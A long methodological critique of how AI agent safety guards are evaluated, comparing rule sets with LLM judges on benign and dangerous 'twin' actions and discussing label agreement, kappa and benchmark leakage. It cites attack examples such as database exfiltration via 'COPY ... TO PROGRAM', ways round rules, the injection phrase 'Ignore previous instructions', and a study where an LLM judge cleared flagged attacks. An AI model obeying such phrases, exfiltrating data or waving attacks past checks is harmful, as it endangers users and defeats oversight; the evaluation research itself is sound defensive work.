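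The other three categories may have failed to improve simply because the pack wasn't designed for them. Yang describes it as covering the cloud, Kubernetes and build pipelines, and its largest gain was in cloud permissions and secrets. There's no obvious reason why such a pack would improve verdicts on database queries or software packages. Yang doesn't list the added rules, say how many there were or report whether any concerned databases. The experiment would support the claim much better if Yang had written rules for all eight categories with equal care.

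A rule could catch the `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` query by matching those words, which few legitimate queries would contain. Yang replies that an attacker has other ways to export a table, such as the `\copy` command, functions on the database server or a program that reads the table page by page. This is a good practical argument against relying on rules, because a developer would have to think of every route. But it doesn't show that rules can't recognise the attacks, since a developer could add a rule for `\copy` too. The argument is then about effort and coverage, which Yang says it isn't.

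The 56.1% is hard to interpret because Yang doesn't give the development sets' size or source, or say how they differ from the 189 actions. If the same person wrote both in the same way, the result is an in-distribution test of the new rules, and a gain of only eight points under such favourable conditions would be a poor result for rule writing. If the development sets covered different threats, the small gain is weaker evidence of what rules can do.

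Yang also reports that a rule set called "cheat" scored 47.6%, or 90 correct verdicts out of 189. Yang describes it in one place as version 1's four rules for names such as `evil.com`, and elsewhere as tuned as heavily as possible to the test's own signatures. The first description seems more likely to be right, because four rules for invented domains would be useless on a corpus that doesn't use them. Rules tuned to the test would probably score much higher, since someone who can see the answers can write a separate rule for each of the 189 actions, which fails only where identical actions have different labels.

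### Can any rule separate the twins?

Yang's argument that rules fail "by construction" holds only for identical twins, and a judge that read only the string would fail on those too. The judges' results can therefore be used to estimate how common identical twins are in the corpus.

If a benign and a dangerous action are identical in everything a judge reads, and the judge gives identical inputs the same verdict, it must make at least one error on the pair. If it allows both, it misses an attack. If it blocks both or sends them to review, it raises a false alarm. A warning counts as both errors. Sonnet 4.6 made two such errors in total, so at most two separate pairs can have looked identical to it. In nearly all the other cases, something in its input must have distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones.

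The information needed to classify an action correctly may have been in its text. In the database example, classifying the command requires knowing what `TO PROGRAM` does. A large language model was probably trained on the documentation, while a rule contains only what its author put in it. On this view, the judges did better because their training covered more about tools and attacks than the rules did, and a rule author could add some of that knowledge by hand.

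The judges may also have had more information than the rules. The judge prompt Yang published with version 1 has a field for a description of the action and an optional section for its context, in addition to the command and its parameters. The June paper doesn't reproduce the prompt used for the 189 actions. If that prompt contained a description such as "send the team's metrics to the monitoring server", part of the judges' lead would come from information the rules didn't use. Giving both the same fields, and then removing the description and context from the judges' prompt, would show whether it did.

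The labels are another reason to doubt that the corpus contains many identical actions with opposite labels. Yang labelled the 300 scenarios in four steps, assessing whether the action can be undone, how far it reaches beyond the project's own files, and whether it involves credentials, then choosing the verdict that fits the resulting risk level. Yang points out that this procedure gives the same label whenever the type and content of an action are the same. Two identical `kubectl get secret` commands therefore can't receive opposite labels, so either the 189 actions contain no such pair, or whoever labelled them used a different rubric.

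LLM judges don't always outperform fixed checks on reworded attacks. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for verifying an agent's shell commands, in which an LLM judge reviews commands that fixed checks have flagged with a warning. The paper tests the system on 600 commands that another agent generated from attack prompts. Of these commands, 449 ran successfully in a sandbox with no guard. The share of commands that did harm was 15.17 points higher with the judge than with the fixed checks alone, or about 91 more commands. The judge sometimes cleared attacks that the fixed checks had flagged.

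The same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote the commands and judged them, and the developers suspect that this is why it let them through. Yang's judges may not have had that problem, and the three best are probably also more capable than Qwen3-Coder-30B. All 600 commands in *CARE* came from attack prompts, so this experiment can't show how often the judge would have correctly allowed harmless commands that the fixed checks had blocked. It does show that a judge that can overrule fixed checks can make a system less safe, which is relevant to Yang's proposal to rely primarily on the judge for unfamiliar data.

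### Too many changes to name a cause

The 189 actions differ from the 630 scenarios in wording, in how actions combine their parts, and in subject matter, with one category for databases and another for monitoring. The mix of labels also differs, and an outside annotator checked the new labels, whereas Yang alone labeled the 300 scenarios. Any of these differences could affect accuracy, and Yang doesn't vary them one at a time.

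The mix of labels can be ruled out as an important cause. If the rules had kept their accuracy on each label from the 630, their score on the new mix would have been

(58 × 0.99 + 44 × 0.96 + 87 × 0.93) / 189 = 95.5%.

That is almost the same as before, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy must come from worse performance within each label. The error rates for benign and dangerous actions confirm this.

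The two sets differ in patching as well as in the actions themselves. Yang had patched the rules using the 630 scenarios but not the 189 actions. If the rules without those patches would have scored 80% on the 630 scenarios (an invented figure), the fall on equal terms would be 32 points instead of 47, and the other 15 points would be due to the patches.

The category results suggest that the rest was due to subject matter as well as rephrasing, which can defeat rules that match text. The rules got 16 of 22 verdicts right on shell persistence, a traditional subject for security rules, but only 8 of 28 on databases. These categories are small and may also differ in how many twins they contain, so this is only weak evidence. A cleaner experiment would reword the 630 scenarios without changing their effects or labels and run the rules again, so that any drop in accuracy would be due to wording.

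### Reuse of 98 actions

Yang reused part of the corpus to develop a memory for the judge. The simplest version finds the most similar past action and copies its verdict. It was right on about 58% of the 98 actions that Yang calls the semantic slice, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. Yang attributes this low accuracy to the twins, because the action most similar to an attack is often a harmless one with the opposite label.

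In the version that worked, the judge reads similar past cases from a memory but still makes its own decision. A case enters the memory only if two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, agree on its verdict. This version raised accuracy on the slice from 70% to 84%. Without the agreement requirement, accuracy reached only 72% because the memory filled up with the judge's own mistakes.

The composition of the slice undermines the distinction between lexical and semantic threats. The slice appears to consist of four categories (network traffic, cloud permissions and secrets, monitoring, and databases), because their sizes add up to 98 and Yang's scores for the same four in the memory experiment add up to the published totals. Yet Yang's other table classes cloud permissions and secrets as mixed, and the added rules helped most in that category, raising correct verdicts from 8 to 14. If all four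 categories count as semantic, rules do make progress on semantic threats, since the added rules raised the number of correct verdicts across the slice from 44 to 53 out of 98, about the same gain in percentage points as on the whole corpus.

The benefit of the memory is also hard to judge. The accuracies of 70% and 84% correspond to 69 and 82 correct verdicts. In the category table, Opus 4.8 judged 84 of what appear to be the same 98 actions correctly without the memory. Since Opus 4.8 also helped to decide which cases entered the memory, the gain may largely come from giving one judge access to a better judge's answers.

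The cases in the memory seem to come from the slice itself. Yang reports that the two judges agreed on 62% of the candidates and that 97% of the admitted verdicts were correct, which fits 61 admitted cases out of 98, with 59 correct. If so, the judge was given verdicts on closely related test actions during the test, and the gain could be smaller on actions from elsewhere. If later versions of AgentTrust are evaluated on this corpus, at least these 98 actions should count as development data.

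## A second annotator who cannot see the first labels

A classifier makes an error on one of the 189 actions when its verdict differs from the label a person chose. If that label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error. Blind relabelling estimates how often this could happen. A second person labels the same actions without seeing the original labels or any classifier's verdicts, and the researcher measures how often the two people agree. Yang's kappa for this agreement on the 189 actions was 0.82.

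Asking a reviewer to approve the existing labels is a much weaker check. A reviewer who sees `rm -rf ~/work/cache` next to the label "allow" may well justify the label by assuming the folder is only a cache, and stop there. Someone who sees only the command has to ask what the folder contains. A reviewer will probably catch labels that are plainly wrong, but a 98% approval rate is weak evidence of how many labels a second person would have chosen independently.

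### Running the procedure

The researcher starts with a written rubric that both annotators follow, such as the four steps Yang used for the 300 scenarios. Without one, two people may disagree only because they mean different things by "warn".

The next step is to hide everything that gives away the answer, not just the expected verdict. The records for the 300 scenarios also contain an expected risk level, a difficulty rating and descriptive tags. In the sample record that Yang prints, the action is `rm /etc/hosts`, the risk is "critical" and one of the tags is "destructive". An annotator who saw those fields could probably guess the verdict without reading the command. In the 189-action corpus, the category name `observability_benign_hard` is also a hint.

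The annotator shouldn't know the researcher's hypothesis either. Someone who has heard that the corpus is full of attacks disguised as routine work will look harder for attacks. The order of the actions can also bias the labels, because an annotator who sees a benign action next to its harmful twin can guess that one of the two is dangerous.

However, the annotator needs at least as much information as the classifier will have. Telling the annotator that the agent is stealing passwords would produce high agreement on `kubectl get secret`, but only because it gives away the label. It's better to provide facts that the classifier could also read, such as the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

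Both people then label alone, and the researcher calculates their agreement before they discuss anything. Adjudication, the settling of disputes, comes afterwards, and is ideally done by a third person who doesn't know who chose which label or what the classifiers predicted. If the original annotator settles every dispute alone, the final labels may be the same as the original ones.

Some disagreements are careless mistakes. Others expose a gap in the rubric, for example if nobody has decided whether deleting a cache that takes an hour to rebuild deserves a warning. The researcher then has to amend the rubric and recheck every label the change affects, including those both annotators agreed on. Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information to label the action. Removing these actions makes the test easier, because actions that people find hard to label are probably hard for classifiers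 too, so the researcher should at least report how many there were.

The last step is to score the classifiers again, once against the second annotator's labels and once against the adjudicated ones. Readers can then see whether any conclusion depends on whose labels the researcher used.

In the main text of the June paper, Yang doesn't say which rubric or fields the outside annotator had, how the disputes were settled, or what the classifiers would score under the annotator's labels. In one place Yang calls the corpus "adversarially relabeled", which is hard to reconcile with a blind procedure, since nobody can contest a label without seeing it.

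### From agreement to kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, starts with the observed agreement, p_o, the share of items on which both annotators chose the same label. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither annotator read the items. Suppose two people label ordinary traffic at random, each choosing allow 95% of the time and block 5% of the time. They will both choose allow on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the actions and both choose block on 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

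This chance agreement is p_e. If the annotators give label k to shares a_k and b_k of the items, then

p_e = Σ a_k · b_k.

Agreement can exceed chance by at most 1 − p_e, and it actually exceeds chance by p_o − p_e. Kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Complete agreement gives 1, and the two random labellers get 0 despite their 90.5%.

Yang gives the kappa but not the observed agreement. It can be recovered from the reconstructed counts of 58 allow, 44 warn and 87 block, if the outside annotator used the three labels in the same proportions:

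p_e = (58² + 44² + 87²) / 189² ≈ 0.36

p_o = 0.36 + 0.82 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.88

The two annotators therefore agreed on about 167 actions and disagreed on about 22. The assumption about proportions makes little difference, because any mix of the three labels that fits the published kappa gives between 21 and 23 disagreements.

With 189 actions, the kappa of 0.82 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.89. In the May paper, Yang recommended that an outsider relabel a sample of the 300 scenarios and expected a kappa above 0.7 for verdicts and above 0.55 for risk levels. The whole interval is above both thresholds, but the 189 actions come from a different corpus, and neither paper reports a relabeling study for the 300 or the 630 scenarios.

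The lower target for risk levels makes sense if people often disagree about them. Yang found that about 35 of the rules' 73 risk-level errors on the 300 scenarios were confusions between "high" and "critical", and considers this boundary subjective even for humans. That may well be true, but showing it takes a second annotator, because with one person's labels we can't tell whether the boundary is subjective or the rules misjudge severity.

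### What 22 disputed labels could change

Suppose the outside annotator was right in every dispute. Each classifier's number of correct verdicts could then rise or fall by as much as 22:

| Classifier | Correct under published labels | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 91 | 69 | 113 |
| Opus 4.8 | 161 | 139 | 183 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 137 | 181 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 136 | 180 |
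| Haiku 4.5 | 143 | 121 | 165 |
| DeepSeek | 132 | 110 | 154 |

The rules' best case is still well below the worst case for any of the three strong judges, so that conclusion holds. It also holds if we leave out the disputed actions. Of the remaining 167, the rules got at most 91 right (54%) and Opus 4.8 got at least 139 right (83%).

Changing a single disputed label can shift the gap between two classifiers by two actions, if one matched the original label and the other matched the outside annotator's. Two such changes in GPT-5.5's favor would put it ahead of Opus 4.8, which leads it by three actions. The rules could overtake DeepSeek, which leads them by 41, only if at least 21 of the 22 disputes were resolved in the rules' favor, which is very unlikely.

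A kappa above 0.7 wouldn't have guaranteed even the main result. With the same mix of labels, 36 disputes would still give a kappa of 0.70. Those disputes could change a gap by up to 72 actions, which is more than Opus 4.8's 70-action lead over the rules. Reporting the number of disputes is therefore more useful than saying that a corpus met its kappa target.

Disputed labels have the largest relative effect on error rates close to zero. GPT-5.5 missed one dangerous action out of 87. If one more action that it allowed should have been labeled "block", its false-negative rate would double from 1.1% to 2.3%. Five such changes would raise Sonnet 4.6's rate from 2.3% to 7.6%. Yang's claim that the system never blocks a benign action would be false if even one blocked action that the original annotator considered dangerous were harmless.

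### The verdict in the middle

Annotators probably disagree most about warn, because it lies between the other two labels. Two sensible people can easily disagree about whether clearing a large cache deserves a warning, but they are less likely to disagree about whether an agent may send the whole users table to a stranger's server.

Yang calls the warn class subjective. If it is, the subjectivity affects the judges' scores much more than the rules' scores, because up to 23 of Opus 4.8's 28 errors could involve warn actions, compared with at most 39 of the rules' 98 errors.

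Yang also says that the rules' remaining errors on the earlier sets are concentrated in the warn class, but the published error rates contradict this. On the 630 scenarios, the rules made 29 errors. Of these, 4 were false alarms and 21 were missed attacks, which leaves at most 4 for the warn class. Subjective labels can't explain most of the 29 errors unless the allow and block labels are also unreliable. A table of how often the two annotators confused each pair of labels would show which labels are in doubt, but Yang doesn't publish one for the 189 actions.

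Ordinary kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement. A dispute between allow and warn counts as much as one between allow and block. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each disagreement a weight w that grows with the distance between the labels:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w · observed share) / (Σ w · share expected by chance).

The sums run over every pair of different labels. If w is 1 for all of them, the result is ordinary kappa. Yang ranks the verdicts by severity as allow, warn, review and block, so we can number them from 0 to 3 and use the difference as the weight. The next table shows three extreme possibilities for the 22 disputes, again assuming that both annotators used the labels in the same proportions:

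| All 22 disputes between | Ordinary kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| allow and warn | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| warn and block | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| allow and block | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The published 0.82 is consistent with both the first case, in which the annotators would agree on every action that should be stopped, and the last, in which they would disagree on whether 22 actions are harmless or should never run. That disagreement would be alarming in a safety test.

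The choice of weights is also a matter of judgement. The step from warn to review determines whether an action runs immediately, so it arguably deserves more weight than the step from allow to warn. A researcher should choose the weights before seeing the labels, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the ones that give the highest kappa.

### When both annotators are wrong

Two annotators can agree on a wrong label. If both overlooked the same ten attacks in the corpus, kappa would still be 0.82, and for any classifier that caught those attacks, the detections would be counted as ten false alarms.

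Misspelt package names are a likely source of such errors. Yang points out that AgentTrust can't recognise a lookalike package without an external database of real names. Both annotators have much the same problem when they read a list of install commands.

Annotators who share a rubric can also share its errors. The rubric for the 300 scenarios always gives identical commands the same label, so two annotators who followed it would agree on every `kubectl get secret`, and both would mislabel the command either when the engineer runs it or when the thief does. Detailed instructions tend to raise kappa because they leave less to judgement, but a higher kappa only shows that people can apply the instructions consistently.

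Choosing annotators with different backgrounds, such as a developer and a security engineer, makes shared errors less likely. The researcher can also recheck a random sample of the labels the annotators agreed on. Some actions can be tested without relying on opinion. Running `find ~/work/shop -delete` in a sandbox shows exactly what it deletes, but not whether the user wanted the folder deleted.

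### A study that left its disputes open

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used outside annotators on a harder labelling problem, which involved texts written by agents rather than actions. When one agent summarises a conversation for another, the summary tends to keep the facts but drop restrictions on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". In one experiment, a program deleted forbidden phrases from the summaries before the next agent read them. That agent's outputs then never contained the phrases, but they could still reveal the secret in other words, so a person had to judge whether they did.

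Two annotators from outside the research team scored 130 of these outputs. Wang and colleagues mixed in six control items to check that the annotators were paying attention, and both got all six right. Agreement was 80.1%, compared with 88% for AgentTrust's corpus, but the kappa was only 0.39. Most outputs leaked nothing, so two people who usually answered "no leak" would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, compared with 36% for AgentTrust's labels.

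The control items may also have inflated the reported agreement. The annotators disagreed on 27 of the 130 outputs, so they agreed on 79.2%. The published 80.1% matches 109 agreements out of 136, so it seems to include the six controls, although Wang and colleagues say they excluded them from the denominator. On the 130 outputs alone, kappa would be between 0.30 and 0.35. Control items can expose a careless annotator, but they are usually easy, so they don't belong in the agreement figure.

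Wang and colleagues didn't adjudicate the 27 disputes. They report only the 10 of 130 outputs that both annotators flagged (7.7%) and call this a conservative floor. If every disputed output were a leak, the rate would be 28% (37 of 130). The experiment therefore shows that deleting phrases doesn't stop all leaks, but the remaining leak rate is quite uncertain.

The annotators differed in how independent they were. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the outside annotators were unpaid colleagues of the researchers. Two of the researchers did the rest of the human labelling without knowing which experimental condition each output came from, and they and their co-authors take care not to call this labelling independent. For the 189 actions, Yang says only that the annotator isn't an author.

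### A language model as second annotator

A language model could relabel thousands of actions for much less than a person would cost. Some of the judges in Yang's experiment would even meet the target for a human annotator. Opus 4.8 matched the labels on 161 of the 189 actions, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. The outside annotator matched them on about 167, only six more. (This comparison assumes that Yang scored the judges against the original labels.)

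The small difference also limits what the corpus can measure. A classifier that reproduced the outside annotator's labels exactly would score about 88%. A score above that may show only that the classifier shares the original annotator's habits, such as when to prefer a warning.

Opus 4.8 can't serve as an annotator in a test of Opus 4.8. If it settled the 22 disputes, its verdicts on them would all count as correct, and its measured accuracy could rise from 85% to as much as 97% without any change in its verdicts. Another company's model would avoid this direct circularity, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, and their labels would then favour LLM judges over rule sets.

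Like the classifiers it checks, an LLM annotator can fail on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues calibrated an LLM judge on human labels to detect leaks. In an experiment with vague privacy instructions, it found 97.8% of the leaks by one model and 94.9% of those by another, and more than 97% of its flags were correct. On outputs produced after forbidden phrases were deleted, it too often flagged general language about sensitive subjects as a leak, so the researchers relied on the human labels instead.

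Models are more useful for finding labels that a person should recheck. Requiring two judges to agree kept most mistakes out of the memory that Yang built. But the judges disagreed on more than a third of the cases, so the method can't replace human labels on the harder ones. A label is still worth rechecking if two models from different companies both contradict it. The researcher should also recheck a random sample of the labels that the models agree with. Otherwise every correction would bring the labels closer to the models' verdicts, and the judges' scores could only go up.

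## Looking for overlap with the development data: the Tri-Guard check and its limits

A high score on supposedly unfamiliar threats means little if the development data contained the same threats. Leakage is any route by which information about the test items reaches a classifier's development, and copied text is the easiest kind to look for. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for copied text in the training data of Tri-Guard, a nine-billion-parameter model that checks an agent's actions before they run.

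Tri-Guard takes as input the user's task, the earlier steps, the agent's stated plan, the proposed tool call and the list of available tools. It outputs "proceed", "refuse" or "update", along with written feedback the agent can use to revise its plan. Sun and colleagues built the training data from 5,288 agent tasks and tested Tri-Guard on two public benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) plants malicious instructions in ordinary tasks or in tool output, while AgentHarm mainly tests whether agents carry out harmful requests.

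### Counting shared spans

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A simple measure of overlap is

overlap = (n-grams of the test text that also occur in the development data) / (all n-grams of the test text).

Sun and colleagues compared the training data with six groups of benchmark text: ASB's tasks, the descriptions of its attack tools and of its harmless tools, and AgentHarm's harmful tasks, harmless tasks and tools. They calculated each group's average n-gram overlap for n = 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 13. Single words and short phrases overlapped noticeably, as they would between any two English texts about tools. The overlap was 0% in every group at n = 10 and n = 13. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

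An average of 0% rules out a few copied items among many clean ones, so it is good evidence that nobody pasted long passages of these texts into the training data. Such accidents do happen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

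However, the check covers only the fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues started from an existing model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its training data may well have included both benchmarks, which were public by 2025.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that leaked training data can't explain the low attack success rate with Tri-Guard on ASB. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded 74% of the time, averaged over four agents and two ways of planting the instructions. The rate fell to 10% with Tri-Guard, but to about 5% with the original Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning did raise the share of users' original tasks that agents completed despite the attack, from 26% to 69%, and leakage could have inflated that gain.

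### Why an exact copy of a command can pass

A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, or none if L is smaller than n. For example, GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, includes a 52-word question about a woman who sells duck eggs, which has 40 spans of 13 words. If someone copies the question and changes one word near the middle, 13 spans change and 27 still match. Two people are very unlikely to write the same 13 words in a row by chance, so a match is strong evidence of copying.

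Neither advantage holds for commands. Take two harmless ones that list recent changes to a file:

- Development data: `git log --oneline -n 20 -- src/cart.py`
- Test item: `git log --oneline -n 5 -- src/login.py`

Each command splits at the spaces into seven tokens. Five tokens of the test item (`git`, `log`, `--oneline`, `-n` and `--`) also occur in the development command, as do three of its six pairs of adjacent tokens (`git log`, `log --oneline` and `--oneline -n`). The last column of the table shows the result when a program first normalises the commands, replacing numbers with NUMBER and paths with PATH. Both commands then become `git log --oneline -n NUMBER -- PATH`.

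| Length of span (n) | Spans in the test item | Shared as written | Shared after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 7 (100%) |
| 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 6 (100%) |
| 3 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 5 (100%) |
| 5 | 3 | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) |
| 8, 10 or 13 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the last row the overlap is 0 divided by 0. A program that treats this as "no overlap" will report 0% even for an exact copy. For example, `rm -rf ~/work/shop` has three tokens if we split at spaces and eight if we also split at punctuation, so a developer could copy it into the training data repeatedly and still pass a check for ten-token spans.

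Shorter spans don't solve the problem, because a tool's syntax requires everyone to write the same words. `git log --oneline` appears in many harmless sessions, so a match on it isn't evidence of copying. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a partial remedy that gives rare n-grams more weight and requires short items to match more closely than long ones. But the search begins with a matching run of eight tokens, so a very short command could still escape it.

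Sun and colleagues compared tasks and tool descriptions, which are mostly prose, so the method suits these texts reasonably well. They didn't compare the tool calls that Tri-Guard reads. Agents produce those calls during the test, but a researcher could save them and search for whole matching calls afterwards.

### What normalising changes

Comparing whole commands after normalising them works for commands of any length and finds copies in which only the names differ. However, commands need different normalisation from prose. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper about a training dataset, converts text to lower case and removes common English words before comparing 13-token spans. Converting commands to lower case would make `git branch -d`, which refuses to delete a branch with unmerged work, identical to `git branch -D`, which deletes it anyway. If the list of common words includes "not", removing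 them could make a database query that deletes inactive users identical to one that deletes active users.

Replacing paths, hosts and identifiers also makes some harmful actions identical to benign ones. `rm -rf ~/work/shop` and its benign twin `rm -rf ~/work/cache` both become `rm -rf PATH`. An upload to the team's monitoring server becomes identical to an upload to an attacker's server, and giving a colleague access to an account becomes identical to giving a stranger access.

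Whether such a match is a problem depends on the classifier. If a rule looks only for `rm -rf`, a test item that changes just the path adds nothing. But a judge that has to work out what the folder contains needs the path to do so, which makes the item a different test. It's therefore better to have a person review normalised matches than to delete them automatically.

### Rephrased copies

Even on long prose, n-gram checks fail if someone rewords the text. Shuo Yang (not the Yang who developed AgentTrust), Chiang and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword each test question, ran a detector, and had the model try again if the detector found a match. In their version of the duck-egg question, the ducks "produce" eggs instead of laying them, and the woman eats three for "her morning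 meal", so a check for ten-token spans no longer finds the copy.

They then trained small language models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and CodeLlama 13B from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Training CodeLlama on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C still raised its score to 48.2%. These are extreme cases because the researchers deliberately trained on a rewording of the entire test.

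Spiesberger and colleagues studied more realistic amounts of duplication. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They estimate that such duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 items in natural training data. Fine-tuning on data with that share of duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no duplicate in the training data. They also tested several published methods for removing test material, using duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo's data, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

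Developers of new models have responded differently. *K2-Horizon* relies on n-grams and acknowledges that the search won't find paraphrased or translated items. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used two similarity measures to select candidates and an LLM judge to check them. It removed only about 0.09% of its later-stage training samples, but those samples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The share of test items affected is what matters for a test score, so a leakage report should give it as well as the share of training data.

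All of this research concerns exam questions and programming problems. The same weakness applies to agent actions, since `find ~/work/shop -delete` shares no two-token span with `rm -rf ~/work/shop`, but the size of the effect may differ.

Mathematics benchmarks and tests of safety classifiers also differ in what counts as cheating. A mathematics benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning, so a model that recognises a reworded question gets undeserved credit. A safety classifier that was trained on deletions with `rm` and then stops the same deletion with `find` has done what its users want. If the developers claim that the classifier handles rephrasing, reworded versions of development threats belong in the test. They count as leakage only if the claim is about new kinds of threat, or if the reworded versions were also in the development data.

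### Reading the nearest neighbours

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v treated as vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can reveal copies that share few words, but it's hard to choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues found that embeddings did not reliably distinguish a reworded question about American history from other questions on the same subject. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled with a similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates, so a filter at that threshold would also have removed many items that weren't.

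The closest match isn't always a duplicate, even when the training data contains one. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the 100 nearest training items for each problem from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems. The nearest item was a duplicate for only 28.4%.

A corpus of actions is small enough for a person to do much of this reading. Checking AgentTrust's 189 external actions against all 930 earlier scenarios would take 175,770 comparisons, but checking each action against only its five nearest scenarios would take 945. At 30 seconds per comparison, that is about eight hours of work. The reader can apply Spiesberger and colleagues' definition by asking whether a classifier that had learned the correct verdict on the earlier scenario would need to learn anything more to judge the new action correctly.

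An LLM judge is cheaper, but it also needs checking. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge's results with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other. A judge could miss similar overlap between actions if the development data contain an attack on cloud folders in general and the test item is the same attack on one particular folder.

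### Shared templates, models and authors

Two datasets can share a pattern without sharing a whole item. ASB's injected instructions follow five templates, of which Sun and colleagues used two. Both templates contain the same 11 words: "Ignore previous instructions. You must strictly adhere to the following instruction". The benchmark pairs 51 tasks with 40 attacks, so these words appear in all 2,040 combinations. If the training data had also contained them, Tri-Guard could have learned to react to the phrase alone.

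The training data contain injection templates that Sun and colleagues took from InjecAgent, another benchmark. The overlap check can't show whether these templates resemble ASB's, because they aren't among the six groups of text it compares. Adding them as a seventh group would have been easy, and 11 words are enough for the check to detect a match at n = 10. A stricter test would have used an ASB template without the words "ignore previous instructions".

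Standard cleaning can hide this kind of leakage. *MixtureVitae*, for example, filters out standard phrases before comparing texts. This makes sense for exams, because different multiple-choice questions often share an identical list of answers, which Yang and colleagues show can produce false matches. In a corpus of attacks, however, the standard phrase may be exactly what the classifier has learned.

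A shared generator is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5. Presumably nobody intended this, and the model was reproducing problems it had seen. GPT-5.4 rewrote many of Tri-Guard's training tasks. If one of the original sources shared a task with ASB or AgentHarm, the rewriting would probably have broken up the long spans, and the check would have found nothing.

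Human authors have equivalent habits, such as calling every attacker's server `evil.com`. Test builders can address this by recording who or what wrote each item and including some items from a different author or model. These records can show how leakage might have occurred, but not how much it affected the score. Different models may also have learned from the same public examples.

### Splitting by scenario, tool or date

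Developers can prevent some overlap by assigning each scenario, with all its variants, to either the development data or the test. If they assign individual actions at random instead, `rm -rf ~/work/shop` may end up in the development data and `rm -rf ~/work/blog` in the test. Assigning whole scenarios still requires someone to decide which actions belong to the same scenario, and the same trick can appear in two scenarios with different stories.

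A stricter method is to hold out a family of tools, for example by developing on shell commands and testing on database queries. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) proposes this for a related system, which reads a small language model's proposed tool call and decides whether to hand the step to a larger model. That system predicts mistakes, not danger. The paper recommends separating the data for calibration, thresholds and final testing by task and, where feasible, by tool family. For tests of distribution shift, the developer should also fix a list of changes before evaluating anything: reworded tool descriptions, more irrelevant tools, a different order of tool specifications, longer sequences of steps and unseen tool families. This prevents the developer from keeping only the changes that the system handles well.

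Younesi acknowledges not running any of these tests of shift. The proposal is sensible, but there's no evidence yet of how it works in practice. One of Younesi's experiments has only four tool families (calendar, email, files and search), and the smallest has two tools, so the result of holding out a family would reflect that family more than new tools in general. Younesi also states that no test task in this experiment, or paraphrase of one, appears in the training or calibration data, but gives no method for checking this.

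Tool families overlap. AgentTrust's example of `COPY ... TO PROGRAM 'curl ...'` is a database query containing a shell command, which a classifier developed only on shell commands might recognise. A rule set is likely to have the opposite problem. As with AgentTrust's added rules, a failure on database queries may only show that nobody wrote rules for databases.

Collecting the test items only after development ends rules out direct copying, which is why Yang and colleagues call for fresh exams that researchers use only once. But someone who writes a test in October 2026 may still use an attack from a 2019 blog post, and a language model asked for new attacks will probably produce variations on old ones. Collecting the items late also stops helping once developers see the failures and patch the rules, as happened with AgentTrust's 630 scenarios.

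Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial LLM judges, so they often have little besides dates for judging overlap. They can give the model the beginning of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest. Yang and colleagues note that a correct completion doesn't prove that the model saw the item. It is even weaker evidence when the item is a command, since anyone who knows the tool can guess that a number follows `git log --oneline -n`.

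### A filter that deletes the hard cases

Benign twins make it risky to remove similar items automatically. Suppose the development data contains `rm -rf ~/work/shop`. The rephrased attack `find ~/work/shop -delete` shares one of its three tokens with that command, while the benign twin `rm -rf ~/work/cache` shares two. A filter strict enough to remove the rephrased attack would therefore also remove the twin.

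Embeddings may not help find overlap. AgentTrust's memory did poorly when it copied the verdict of the most similar past action. Yang found that copying only very close matches didn't solve the problem, since no similarity cut-off reached 95% accuracy with either kind of retrieval. Even some of the closest matches evidently had opposite labels. A similarity filter would remove these pairs first, which would make the remaining test easier.

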